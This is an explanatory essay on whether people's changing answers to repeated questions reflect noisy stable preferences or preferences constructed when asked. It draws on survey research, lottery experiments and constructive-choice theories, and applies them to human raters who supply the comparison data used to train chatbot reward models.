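# Do inconsistent repeated answers show that preferences are constructed when people are asked?

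## The same question, two different answers

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Survey researchers have known this since at least the 1940s, and they still disagree about why. One account is that a person already has a stable preference and reports it with some error or chance mixed in. The other is that the person had no settled preference and formed one when asked, from whatever the task and the setting brought to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. The dispute now also concerns the people whose judgments companies use to train AI systems.

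Suppose a rater, whose job is to compare or score AI outputs, reads two replies on Monday to a chatbot user's question about how to get a landlord to fix a boiler. Reply A is short and blunt, and Reply B is longer and more tactful. She picks A. On Thursday she sees the same question and replies again, and she picks B. Her instructions are the same, she has learned nothing about boilers or landlords since Monday, and she does not remember the pair. Researchers do run repetitions of this kind. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot replies that draw on stored facts about them, had ten participants judge the same pairs of replies again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden.

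The rater may have had no preference until she had to state one, in which case neither of her two answers was the true one.

### Preference, elicitation, flip rate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. This means that it concerns value rather than fact, belongs to someone, and compares one thing with another. If the rater only thinks that A is a good reply, she does not yet have a preference, because "good" applies to one item at a time. If she considers A and B equally good, she is indifferent between them. She may also have no ranking of the two, not even a tie. Philosophers call preferences with such gaps incomplete. These gaps are not strange, since someone who knows which of five dishes she likes best has no need to rank the other four.

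In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices and to drop all reference to mental states. On that definition, the rater preferred A on Monday and B on Thursday, and there is no preference behind the choices to look for. Most economists did not follow Samuelson that far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychological reading, on which a preference is a mental state, now appears to dominate in both economics and psychology, though philosophers still argue over what economists mean by the term. It makes sense to ask whether a preference existed before the question only on a psychological reading, because a person may or may not be in that state when the question comes.

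Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to state or show a preference. The psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews experiments that elicit preferences by asking people to choose between two gambles, name the lowest price at which they would sell each one, or rate how attractive each one is. Raters of language model replies are given similar tasks. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces where raters score a single reply from 1 to 5, and the more common kind where they mark which of two replies they prefer and by how much.

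An answer flips when someone is asked the same question in the same way twice and answers differently. The flip rate can be measured across people, as the share whose answer changes, or within one person, as the share of her answers that change. The rate across people doesn't determine the rate for each person. If 25 out of a hundred people flip, all hundred could have had a one-in-four chance of flipping, or fifty could be people who never flip and fifty people who choose by coin toss each time.

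Researchers also have to decide what counts as a change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" and checked only whether people favored the same reply again, so a move from "much" to "slightly" on the same side did not count. Scores from 0 to 100 need a cut-off because few people give exactly the same number twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set theirs at a gap of fifteen points.

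Flips are common by any of these measures. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, the political scientists Jenke and King (2026) found an average flip rate of about 23 percent over 53 surveys with two-option questions. Answering by coin toss would give a rate of 50 percent.

### When a repetition is clean

A changed answer is worth interpreting only if the second asking repeated the first. Jenke and King list three conditions for a true repeat, which they think earlier researchers mostly left unstated.

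Two different answers to the same question are inconsistent only if nothing relevant changes between the two times it is asked. The usual problem is new information. If the rater chooses reply A on Monday and learns on Wednesday that it gets tenancy law wrong, she can switch to reply B on Thursday without being inconsistent. Thursday's question has a different meaning from Monday's, even though the words are the same.

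For the two answers to be independent, the rater must also have forgotten the first time she was asked. If she remembers picking A, she may pick it again to save effort or to avoid looking erratic, and her second answer is then just a copy of the first. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) note in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* that researchers who repeat a question assume the measurements are independent, and that critics have long argued that memory undermines this assumption.

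The remaining condition is that dropout is unrelated to how steady people's answers are. Those who return for a second session may well be more careful, which would make their flip rate lower than the rate for everyone who took part in the first. The repeat sessions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could have this problem, because only ten participants did the repeat, while the study's main analysis covers 87 people.

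The conditions are hard to meet together because they require different gaps between the two interviews. After six months, people will have forgotten the question, but they will also have read the news, changed jobs and in many cases stopped replying to invitations. Asking again within the hour largely avoids those problems, but people will still remember their first answer. Memory probably hides flips that would otherwise have occurred, while new information adds flips that have nothing to do with unsteady preferences.

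For decades the standard compromise was the panel survey, in which researchers question the same people again weeks, months or years later, even though some drop out. Jenke and King use a newer design, built on work by Clayton and colleagues, in which people answer the same question twice in one sitting. The question describes two options, such as two candidates for office, by a list of attributes. Respondents then answer several more questions of the same form, with the attributes shuffled, before they see the original again. The similar questions are meant to make the original harder to remember.

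The rater's gap of three days is somewhere in the middle. She could easily remember a reply with a good joke in it for that long, but probably not the thirtieth pair of bland replies.

### What could explain the rater's two answers

Suppose that the repetition was clean. There are still at least six ways to get from A on Monday to B on Thursday.

She may have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, skimming, or mixing up the two columns at the end of a long shift. People who manage rating work often interpret changed answers this way. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes to slip duplicates into a rater's workload, treat her agreement with herself as a sign of how committed she is, and let her contract depend on it, because a fully committed rater should be highly consistent over time. That is reasonable for clicking errors, but it assumes that an attentive rater always has a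 stable preference to report.

Or she made no mistake, and her judgment varied by chance around a stable preference. She might lean toward A overall, but the weight she gives to brevity changes slightly from hour to hour, and on Thursday it happened to be low. The psychologist Amos Tversky took this view of repeated choices in 1969, in a passage that Regenwetter and Dana quote, and attributed the inconsistencies to "inherent variability or momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process." Unlike a slip, which she would take back if someone pointed it out, each answer was one she would have stood by when she gave it.

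Chance affects a choice most when someone is nearly indifferent, so near-indifference and chance variation are not really competing explanations. If A and B seem almost equally good to her, a very small fluctuation is enough to change her choice, and it matters little which one she picks. Raters and users see such pairs all the time. Lambert reproduces one that ChatGPT offered him for comparison, with two replies very close in content.

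She may also have changed her mind, which people can do by thinking things over, without learning anything new. If by Thursday she had come to believe that tact matters more than speed when dealing with landlords, then each answer accurately reported what she preferred at the time, and we would expect her to choose B again if asked the following week.

All of these explanations assume that she was in some definite state on Monday before she read the replies, even if that state was close to a tie. But perhaps she had no ranking beforehand on either day, and built one each time from what she noticed. The shortness of A may have stood out on Monday, and the courtesy of B on Thursday, when she had just read a run of curt replies. *Measurement*, a paper on age and self-reports in surveys, describes this as normal when people answer opinion questions, because they can rarely retrieve a finished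 answer and so form one from the information accessible at that moment.

*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) gives the example of an expectant father shopping for his first stroller. He notices that some strollers are heavier than others, but a heavy stroller could be more stable or harder to steer, and he does not know which he should care about. A mother who has owned a heavy stroller knows at once that she wants a light one. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of thing and settle into stable ones with experience, so both accounts are right some of the time.

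A person can have a preference without having an answer ready. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that can close in only one way, given enough reflection, from gaps that could close in several. In the first case, the person's other attitudes have already fixed the answer, and she works it out as she would a sum. "Constructed" fits the second case much better, because more than one answer was possible.

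Finally, she may have no opinion and pick a reply only because the form requires an answer. Such an answer is called a non-attitude, a term that goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 work on voters. People give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The line between a non-attitude and a constructed preference is blurry, as Ghafouri and colleagues admit. They draw it by whether the content gives a rater real considerations to weigh. Unlike two nearly identical greetings, two replies to a touchy political question give her such considerations, even if she weighs them differently on different days.

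The log shows A and then B in each of these cases. One explanation doesn't have to cover all of a rater's work, since she may slip on one pair, construct a preference on another and have no view on a third.

### How raters' answers become a reward model

Developers of chatbots use answers like hers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They have a language model write two or more replies to the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. They use a large number of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. They adjust it until the replies that raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, usually using the Bradley-Terry model to turn scores into predicted choices. Then they train the language model further to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Lambert explains that developers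 use this indirect method because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a reply, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Developers also use judgments from AI systems in place of human ones, and the exact mix used for the latest models is not public.

Whether a preference existed before the question affects what developers can learn from the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the assumptions behind RLHF as a chain: the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling many answers recovers the signal when raters disagree. If a rater has a stable preference and reports it with random noise, collecting more answers is in principle an easy remedy for flips, since the errors largely cancel. If she builds her preference while reading, more answers collected through the same interface may only give a more precise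 measure of what that interface brings to mind. If she has no opinion, there is no preference to recover, but her click still enters the training data and looks the same as any other. Some early projects used a scale with an even number of steps, which rules out a tie. Even where there is a button for a tie, it records that two replies are equally good, not that the rater has no view.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a broader challenge to the way researchers try to fit AI systems to human wishes. It disputes the common assumption that a reward function can represent what people prefer, partly on the grounds that preferences are constructed.

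Raters can still have preferences beforehand, even though the replies are always new to them. Before Monday, the rater had seen neither A nor B, so she could not have preferred one to the other. But she could have had general preferences, such as for accuracy or brevity, that settle the comparison as soon as she reads the two replies. They probably do settle it when only one reply answers the question, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that stable preferences likely underlie many such judgments. The boiler case is harder because she likes both brevity and tact, and she may never have had to decide how much of one she would give up for the other.

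## Stable preferences reported with noise

Suppose the rater had decided how to weigh brevity against tact long before Monday, and her taste in replies has not changed since. Then she preferred the same reply on both days, and noise changed at least one of her answers.

Answers can vary like this even when the quantity being judged is fixed. When people see two clouds of dots too briefly to count them and have to say which has more, they make random errors, and they need a bigger difference to tell two large clouds apart than two small ones. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, review experiments of this kind and propose that people's choices between gambles vary for the same reason. A preference is harder to check than a number of dots, so the comparison shows only that varying answers are compatible with a stable preference.

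### Where the noise can enter

In an invented example for comparing the main noise models, reply A scores 8 for brevity and 3 for tact, and reply B scores 4 for brevity and 7 for tact. The rater puts a weight *w* on tact and 1 − *w* on brevity. If *w* is 0.45, A is worth 5.75 to her and B is worth 5.35, so she slightly prefers A. A third reply, C, scores 6 for brevity and 2 for tact, which makes it worth 4.2. Economists say that A dominates C, because A scores higher on both counts and so beats C whatever weight she uses.

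Noise could enter after she has made up her mind. She knows that she prefers A, but with some small probability *e* she clicks B anyway:

P(A) = 1 − *e* if v(A) > v(B), and *e* if v(A) < v(B)

Here P(A) is the chance that she picks A, and v(A) and v(B) are what the replies are worth to her. This is the slip model, though economists often call the slip a tremble. Harless and Camerer (1994) used such a constant error rate to compare theories of risky choice on 23 data sets.

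Noise could also enter while she judges how good each reply is. In a random utility model, each reply has a fixed value and picks up a fresh random term, ε, every time she looks at it. She picks A when

v(A) + ε(A) > v(B) + ε(B)

Her chance of picking A then depends on how far apart the two fixed values are. With the most common assumption about the random terms, the formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B)) / *s*))

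where *s* is the size of the noise. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model that developers use to train reward models.

Finally, the weight itself could vary. In a random preference model, she draws a new *w* each time and then chooses without any error:

P(A) = the probability of drawing a *w* for which v(A) > v(B)

With the numbers above, A is better whenever *w* is below 0.5. If her weight is equally likely to fall at any point between 0.25 and 0.65, she picks A 62.5 percent of the time. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) makes the same distinction between these last two models for lotteries. One adds a random error to a fixed utility function, and in the other the utility function itself is random.

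The slip model clearly describes a stable preference. Random utility does too if ε stands for carelessness or misjudgment, because v(A) and v(B) stay fixed. But ε could also stand for a real, passing liking for a reply, in which case the rater's ranking changes from moment to moment even though v(A) and v(B) don't. The formula is the same on both readings, so no amount of choice data can distinguish them.

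Random preference is a more doubtful case, because the rater does not hold a single ranking of A and B all week. The range of weights and how often each one comes up do stay the same. That seems enough for a weaker sense of "stable preference", since the range existed before the question and does not depend on how anyone asks it. For many pairs, such as A and C, every weight in the range also gives the same ranking.

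The name "stable preferences" stops fitting if the range itself drifts. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) mentions experiments by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum suggesting that people's preferences resemble those they held shortly before, and a proposal to model this as a random walk, which has no center to return to. If the rater's weight on tact moves like that, it would be more natural to say after a few months that she changed her mind.

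### How often an answer should flip

All these models give the rater some probability *p* of picking A, and the flip rate follows from it. She can flip in two ways. She picks A and then B with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and B and then A with probability (1 − *p*)*p*. Adding them gives

flip rate = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The derivation assumes that *p* is the same on both occasions and that her first answer has no effect on her second. A clean repetition is meant to make both assumptions true.

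The flip rate is highest, at 50 percent, when *p* is one half. So a rate reliably above 50 percent would count against any model of this kind, because it would mean people were avoiding their earlier answer or their probabilities had changed between the two answers.

In a random utility model, *p* and the flip rate both depend on the gap between the two values. With *s* set to 1, answers flip half the time when the two replies have equal value. A gap of 1 point gives *p* = 0.73 and a flip rate of 39 percent. The rate falls to 21 percent at 2 points, 9 percent at 3 points, and about 1 percent at 5 points. Flips should therefore become much rarer as the gap widens, even though the amount of noise stays the same.

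The flip rate in a group also depends on how much people differ. Suppose that half of a group picks A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. About 50 percent pick A in each round, as they would if everyone tossed a coin, but only 18 percent change their answer between rounds. If *p* is a person's probability of picking A, the group's flip rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*) at the average *p*, minus twice the variance of *p* across people. Jenke and King found a flip rate of 23 percent in surveys, which would mean that people gave their favored answer 87 percent of the time only if everyone were equally steady.

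The noise models' predictions differ most for comparisons that ought to be easy. Here are the invented replies again, with a slip rate of 10 percent, *s* = 1 for random utility, and the range of weights given above for random preference.

| Model | Picks A over B | Flip rate, A and B | Picks A over C | Flip rate, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 90% | 18% | 90% | 18% |
| Random utility | 60% | 48% | 82% | 29% |
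| Random preference | 62.5% | 47% | 100% | 0% |

On the slip model, the rater is as likely to flip on the easy pair, A and C, as on the hard pair, A and B. On the random preference model, she never picks C over A, because no weight she could draw favors C. On the random utility model, she sometimes picks C, but less often than she flips on the hard pair. A researcher can't learn much about which model is right from the hard pair, where random utility and random preference give almost the same numbers, but can learn much more from an easy one.

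### Lottery choices asked twice

Economists have mostly tested these models with lotteries, which are gambles with stated prizes and chances. Lotteries suit these tests because all the relevant facts are on the screen, so a participant is unlikely to learn anything between two askings that would make a 30 percent chance of £20 a better or worse deal.

Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people to choose between 100 pairs of lotteries and then repeat all 100 choices on a separate day. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, lists six experiments from 1989 to 2001 in which participants switched a substantial share of their choices when asked again, even when only a few minutes had passed. People's finances and knowledge change little in a few minutes, so new information is a poor explanation for those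 switches.

In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) used repeated problems to compare the slip, random utility and random preference models. Some of the problems had a dominated option, like reply C. The slip model did poorly overall. The random utility model predicted that people would choose the dominated option more often than they did. The random preference model predicted that they would never choose it, but a few people did.

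Each of the simple models failed, but in a way that fits the general idea of noise quite well. People rarely got the obvious comparisons wrong, as we should expect if flips become rarer when the gap between the options grows. The few dominated choices look like slips on top of some other source of variation. Bhatia and Loomes similarly conclude from this evidence and later work that models fit best when they include noise in both the preference and the response.

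Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, describe another problem with random utility. Economists usually represent risk aversion by assuming that each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. For someone extremely risk averse, this makes the values of all the lotteries nearly equal, while the random terms stay the same size. The model then predicts, implausibly, that the most cautious people will pick the safe and risky lotteries about equally often.

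Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six restrictions that researchers commonly place on choice probabilities, without assuming a particular noise model. They used pairs of lotteries that offered the same prizes, first with high chances and then with proportionally lower ones. Two of the restrictions held up, one for the group as a whole and one for individuals. The assumptions about how people differ all failed, which is a problem for estimating the noise in a group from a single average, such as the 87 percent above.

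If the flips come from noise, practice might reduce them. In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, Hey found that the noise seemed to decrease with repetition for some participants but not for others. Wilcox notes that in several experiments people drifted toward safer choices as they repeated the problems, and suggests that the random part of their decisions was probably shrinking a little. If so, *p* differs slightly between the two occasions, and 2*p*(1 − *p*) is only an approximation.

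People with perfectly stable preferences can look surprisingly inconsistent. Wilcox simulated people whose attitudes to risk never changed and tried to predict 50 of their choices from 100 others that involved different prizes. The true choice probabilities explained 60 or 70 percent of the differences between people in how often they chose the safer option, but probabilities estimated from the 100 choices explained barely 10 percent. A researcher who got the lower figure from real participants might well conclude that they had no general attitude to risk, even though the simulated people did have one. Most studies collect far fewer than 100 choices per person.

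### Noise that looks like bias

Noise can make people's choices lean consistently in one direction, as well as scatter their answers. Bhatia and Loomes show that random errors don't always cancel out when there is noise in more than one place.

Their main example is a choice between $5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $10, which have the same expected value. A hypothetical person values an amount *x* at *x* to the power α. When α is below 1, she is risk averse and prefers the $5. When it is above 1, she prefers the gamble. Her α averages 0.9 but varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, so she is risk averse 60 percent of the time. The example also adds response noise, using the logistic formula with *s* = 1.

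She takes the gamble 53 percent of the time, even though at most moments she would rather have the $5, because the two kinds of noise interact. When α is 0.4, all the values are small and the $5 is ahead by only 0.65. Response noise often overturns so small a lead, so she gambles 34 percent of the time even in her most cautious moments. When α is 1.4, the gamble is ahead by about 3 and she takes it 95 percent of the time. Her cautious moments are more common, but response noise overrides her preference more often in them. She would gamble 43 percent of the time with only response noise, and 40 percent with only a varying α.

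Bhatia and Loomes find similar effects in other well-known patterns. People tend to take a 1 percent chance of $10 over a sure 10 cents, but a sure $9.90 over a 99 percent chance of $10. In the calculations, someone who on average weighs probabilities correctly shows the same pattern if the weighting varies and the responses are noisy. Psychologists usually attribute the pattern to people giving too much weight to small probabilities. Bhatia and Loomes find the same for impatience. A simulated person whose discount rate fluctuates around a fixed average chooses $5 now over $10 in a week 79 percent of the time, but 48 percent of the time when both payments are delayed by three months. Researchers often attribute such a shift to an extra preference for immediate rewards.

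Bhatia and Loomes chose the noise levels in these calculations, and they say it is hard to know how large the effect is in real data. The effect also requires a curved relationship between the thing that varies and the resulting values, as with α here. In the boiler example, the value of a reply is a plain weighted sum, so symmetric noise in the weight and the response could not turn an average lean toward A into a majority for B. But nobody knows whether real raters weigh replies so simply. A systematic pattern therefore does not by itself refute stable preferences. Anyone who wants to use such a pattern to refute them has to show that plausible amounts of noise wouldn't produce it.

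### Noise in taking in the options

Most random utility models assume that a person computes an option's value correctly and that error enters afterward. Khaw, Li and Woodford place the error earlier, in how the person registers the amounts of money. In their account, someone can correctly repeat that a gamble's prize is $24 and still rely on a rough sense of that amount when deciding whether the gamble is worth taking.

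In their model, an amount *X* produces an internal impression *r*, drawn from a normal distribution centered on log *X* with variance ν². Because the impression is unreliable, the best guess about the amount combines it with what amounts are usually like. If the logarithms of the amounts on offer have variance σ², the guess moves only a fraction

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

as far as the impression does, on a logarithmic scale. Large amounts therefore seem smaller than they are and small amounts seem larger, compared with the typical amount. The person then picks whichever option has the higher expected payoff according to these guesses.

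This produces risk aversion in someone who only wants as much money as possible. If she could choose between $10 for certain and a 50 percent chance of a larger prize, then with perfect impressions she would be indifferent when the prize was $20. If β is 0.8, the ratio between the two amounts seems smaller than it is, and the prize has to be about $23.80 before she takes the gamble half the time. With noisier impressions and a β of two-thirds, it has to be about $28.30. One parameter, ν, controls both how random her choices are and how cautious she appears.

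The model therefore makes some predictions that could easily have been wrong, and several have been correct. Khaw and colleagues report that participants whose choices were more random also tended to be more risk averse. A replication by Garcia and colleagues found the same, and also linked both randomness and risk aversion to a separate measure of how imprecisely people represent numbers. In other experiments, people became more risk averse when they had to keep something else in mind, and their choices became less random when the payoffs covered a narrower range. If risk aversion is a basic taste and noise is separate from it, there is no particular reason for the two to vary together.

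*Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* (Mezzadri and Woodford, 2026) suggests that some of the noise arises when people compare the options. The researchers showed 112 participants seven pairs of numbers, one at a time, for 0.5 or 0.9 seconds each, and paid them for correctly judging which side had the higher average. The difficult trials used the same two sets of numbers but varied which numbers appeared together. People were most accurate when the numbers in each pair were close in size.

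If participants had formed a noisy estimate of each side separately and then compared the two, the pairing would have made no difference. So the usual random utility story, in which people value each option separately from its competitor, is wrong at least in this task. A rater who reads two replies side by side may also compare them point by point. Many psychologists take this dependence on the alternatives as a sign that people construct their preferences, but the participants here were comparing averages, which have nothing to do with taste, and there was a correct answer every time.

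### Is noise just a name for what nobody has explained?

The most serious objection to this account is that "noise" may be a label for ignorance. Under the model, the rater's two answers agree because of her preference and disagree because of noise. Bhatia and Loomes strengthen the objection by showing that noise can also imitate some systematic biases. With enough freedom to choose where the noise enters and how large it is, one could probably fit a stable preference to almost any set of answers.

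Part of the reply is that noise should increase under conditions that make people careless. Belzil and Jagelka tested this with 1,224 Canadian high school seniors, who each made 55 choices between lotteries for real money. They separated errors that students could avoid by trying harder from students' remaining uncertainty about what they wanted. The avoidable errors were more common when the tasks were more complex, less was at stake, or the students were tired.

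In the experiment's simpler task design, the risky lottery became steadily more or less attractive down a list, and the first and last choices were easy for most people. Whether a student's estimated risk aversion was above or below the point of indifference explained 75 percent of the variation between students' choices in this design, but only 20 percent in the more complex one. The same students did both, so it would be strange to conclude that they had preferences about risk only during the simpler tasks. A student's estimated tendency to make an effort also predicted how noisy her choices were in a separate task with more than two lotteries, and how well she did on a literacy and numeracy test with nothing at stake. The estimate shouldn't predict either of these if it is only a label for variation the researchers couldn't explain.

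The study also suggests that asking again may not remove the noise. Ignoring the avoidable errors on the complex tasks put the estimate of risk aversion off by about 50 percent for the median student. Belzil and Jagelka expect this sort of bias to persist in repeated measurements, because the same confusing task tends to produce the same errors each time. More answers help when errors are equally likely in either direction, but in this study they were not.

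Belzil and Jagelka warn against treating unstable answers as proof that people have no true preferences. Their model, however, assumes that such preferences exist. A good fit can show that this assumption is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the assumption is true.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption of stable preferences more directly, by working out what it predicts when people both choose between lotteries and put a value on them. Psychologists have long used this comparison to argue that preferences are constructed. The model allows choices and valuations to have different amounts of noise. Its basic version requires only that if a person chooses the safer lottery more than half the time, her valuations also favor it more than half the time. Across a group of people, this rules out little. Even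 with the strictest assumptions about noise and about how people differ, half of all possible combinations of results are consistent with stable preferences. In two collections with a total of 747 experiments, 80 to 90 percent were consistent with stable preferences.

Passing such an easy test provides little support for stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on the 424 experiments that had choices and valuations from the same people. They assumed that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, which yields much more precise predictions, and sorted the data into 84 groupings. This time they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80 percent of the groupings. The complaint that a noise model can fit any result is therefore mistaken, at least when the model specifies the form of the noise. But the test checks stable preferences and the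 normality assumptions together, so the rejections could mean that people's preferences differed between choosing and valuing, or that their preferences were stable and the noise was not normal.

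## What it means to say that a preference is constructed

If people in those experiments really had different preferences when choosing and when valuing, each task must have helped produce the preference they had while doing it. That would count as construction, but psychologists use the word for several claims, one of which is compatible with a stable preference.

### Three claims of different strength

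The weakest claim is that people work out their answers when asked. Most adults know that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to calculate 17 × 24. They sometimes get it wrong, but the correct answer is 408 before they start. The rater is in the same position with replies A and B if she already had fixed weights for brevity and tact. Switching her choice when asked again would then be an error in applying those weights, so this claim amounts to a stable preference plus noise.

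A stronger claim is that the weights depend on the task. Perhaps the rater gives brevity more weight when she chooses between two replies than when she scores each one from 1 to 5, even though both tasks should measure the same thing. On this view, she has values before she is asked, but no fixed weights for them.

Weights can also vary for good reasons. Someone who wants soup on cold days and salad on hot ones has a stable preference that depends on the weather, and a rater may care more about brevity when the chatbot's user is in a hurry. Changing weights conflict with stable preferences only when they change because of something the rater wouldn't count as a reason, such as the layout of the form. Even then, the conflict doesn't extend to pairs like A and C, where the weights make no difference.

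The strongest claim is that nothing relevant existed before the question. This means that nothing in the rater's earlier attitudes favored either reply, not that her mind was blank. Whatever determined her reply therefore came from the situation. She may have built a preference from what she noticed, or she may have answered without having an opinion, which is called a non-attitude.

| Claim | What exists before the question | Same question again | Same options, different task |
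|---|---|---|---|
| People compute answers from stable values | Values and fixed weights | Same answer, apart from noise | Same answer, apart from noise |
| Weights depend on the task | Values without fixed weights | Same answer if the same weights come up | Answers shift in a consistent direction |
| Nothing relevant exists | Nothing that favors either option | Depends on what the situation supplies | Depends on what the situation supplies |

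None of these claims alone implies that answers will flip. If the rater's weights depend on the task, and Thursday's task is the same as Monday's, she should use the same weights and pick the same reply. To explain her flip, a defender of task-dependent weights has to add that something else differed, such as the curt replies she had just read on Thursday. Psychologists who hold the constructive view accept this. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) argues that stable preferences are compatible with theories of construction. A person who constructs her answer the same way every time will answer as consistently as someone who retrieves it from memory.

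### Slovic and the third umpire

Slovic's 1995 article opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had used to describe three views of preference. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist as body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can. Another calls them as they are. On this view, people know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, people construct their preferences when asked, and Slovic thinks the evidence fits it best.

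Someone who calculates 17 × 24 constructs her answer when asked, but there was a correct answer before she started. So to show that preferences are constructed, Slovic needs evidence that the work people do before answering could have led to a different answer for reasons unrelated to the options, as well as evidence that they do such work.

One of his own experiments, published in 1975, is evidence of this kind. Participants first adjusted pairs of options, such as baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs, until the two seemed equally good. In a later session, they chose between the options they had matched. If the options were tied, participants should have picked each about half the time. Instead they tended to pick whichever was better on the more important attribute, such as the player with the higher batting average. The simplest explanation is that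 people give the important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching, although lopsided errors in the matching could have the same effect.

Slovic limits the claim to judgments and choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and his examples include jobs, homes and surgical treatments. For these, he argues, people don't consult a "master list" of preferences. They may drop whatever the options have in common, ignore small differences, or think up new advantages for one option until the choice feels easy. Most of his evidence comes from changing how people are asked for their preferences, so it shows little directly about what happens when the method stays the same.

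### Choosing how to choose

The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson give a more detailed account of how people construct preferences. In their basic model, a person has several decision strategies and picks the one that best balances accuracy and effort for the task. Suppose the rater compares A with a new reply, D, which scores 7 for both brevity and tact. If she weighs both attributes, D wins by 7 to 5.75. But if she is in a hurry and looks only at brevity, the attribute she cares about most, A wins by 8 to 7.

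This account predicts that the rater's answers will flip mostly on pairs like A and D, where a quick strategy and a careful one disagree, and that they will flip in a consistent direction as she gets tired or runs short of time. If she has the same time and energy on both occasions, she should use the same strategy and give the same answer.

It is less clear that the account conflicts with stable preferences. A strategy can only be accurate by some standard, and the obvious one here is what the rater would pick if she carefully applied all her weights. By that standard, she prefers D, and picking A is a mistake caused by a shortcut. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993), in *Constructive processes in decision making*, call this basic model too restrictive. They argue that people also build strategies while deciding, and change them as they learn how the problem is laid out. The rater might start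 by weighing both attributes, notice that A and D are almost equally short, and decide on tact alone. A different layout might have led her to notice something else first. If she would stand by either answer, it is hard to say which route was accurate.

In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) write that consumers often lack well-defined preferences because they can process only so much information, but they accept that people have firm and stable preferences for some things. Other researchers have sometimes made the view sound more extreme. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) attributes to Payne, Bettman and Johnson the position that preferences are discontinuous and imprecise, "to the extent that preferences exist at all."

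### Answers from a small sample of considerations

*Confidence in Personal Preferences* (Koriat, 2012) presents a model that applies directly to repeated answers. Suppose someone asks whether you would rather buy groceries at a supermarket or an open-air market. You might remember your last trip, notice that it is hot today, or recall that the market doesn't stock everything you need. Next time, other things may come to mind. In the model, each person has a fairly stable pool of considerations about a question and draws a small sample from it on each occasion. In the version Koriat simulated, every consideration favors one option or the other, and the person stops after three in a row favor the same option, or after seven at most. Confidence depends on how consistently the sampled considerations favor one option.

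The flip rate depends on the make-up of the pool and on how many considerations the rater draws. Suppose 70 percent of her considerations favor A and, for simplicity, that she always draws seven and goes with the majority. She then picks A 87 percent of the time, and her flip rate is 22 percent. If she draws only three, her flip rate rises to 34 percent. If 90 percent of the pool favors A and she draws seven, her flip rate is less than 1 percent.

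The model also predicts that people will feel less sure when they give their less common answer. If 70 percent of the pool favors A, six or seven of the seven considerations will favor A about a third of the time, but six or seven will favor B only 0.4 percent of the time. So when the rater picks B, her sample is nearly always split, with two or three considerations favoring A.

Koriat tested this with 41 students in Haifa, who answered 60 everyday questions, such as whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat. They answered the list five times, in two sessions a week apart, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When a student gave one answer four times and the other once, confidence averaged 69 for the usual answer and 41 for the other. All 26 students in this comparison showed the difference. First-round confidence also predicted whether students would repeat an answer,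 averaging 82 for answers they gave again in at least two of the four later rounds and 51 for answers they gave again once or never.

The students repeated their first answer 97 percent of the time, far more often than the respondents in Jenke and King's surveys. This may be partly because dogs and cats are more familiar than made-up candidates for office. But the students saw the list three times in the first session, with only a questionnaire between rounds, so they probably repeated some answers from memory that they would otherwise have changed.

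The confidence results are hard to reconcile with the slip model. A student who clicked the wrong option should have felt about as sure as usual, unless she noticed the mistake. The results don't rule out random utility, however, because when chance makes the weaker option seem better, it usually seems only slightly better, and a person who can sense how small the difference is will feel less sure.

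Koriat presents the results as consistent with the view that people construct preferences on the spot. Yet in the model, the pool of considerations exists before the question and stays much the same from one occasion to the next. If each sample from the pool is random, the rater has a fixed chance of picking A, as in the noise models. The model conflicts with a stable preference only if the task affects which considerations come to mind.

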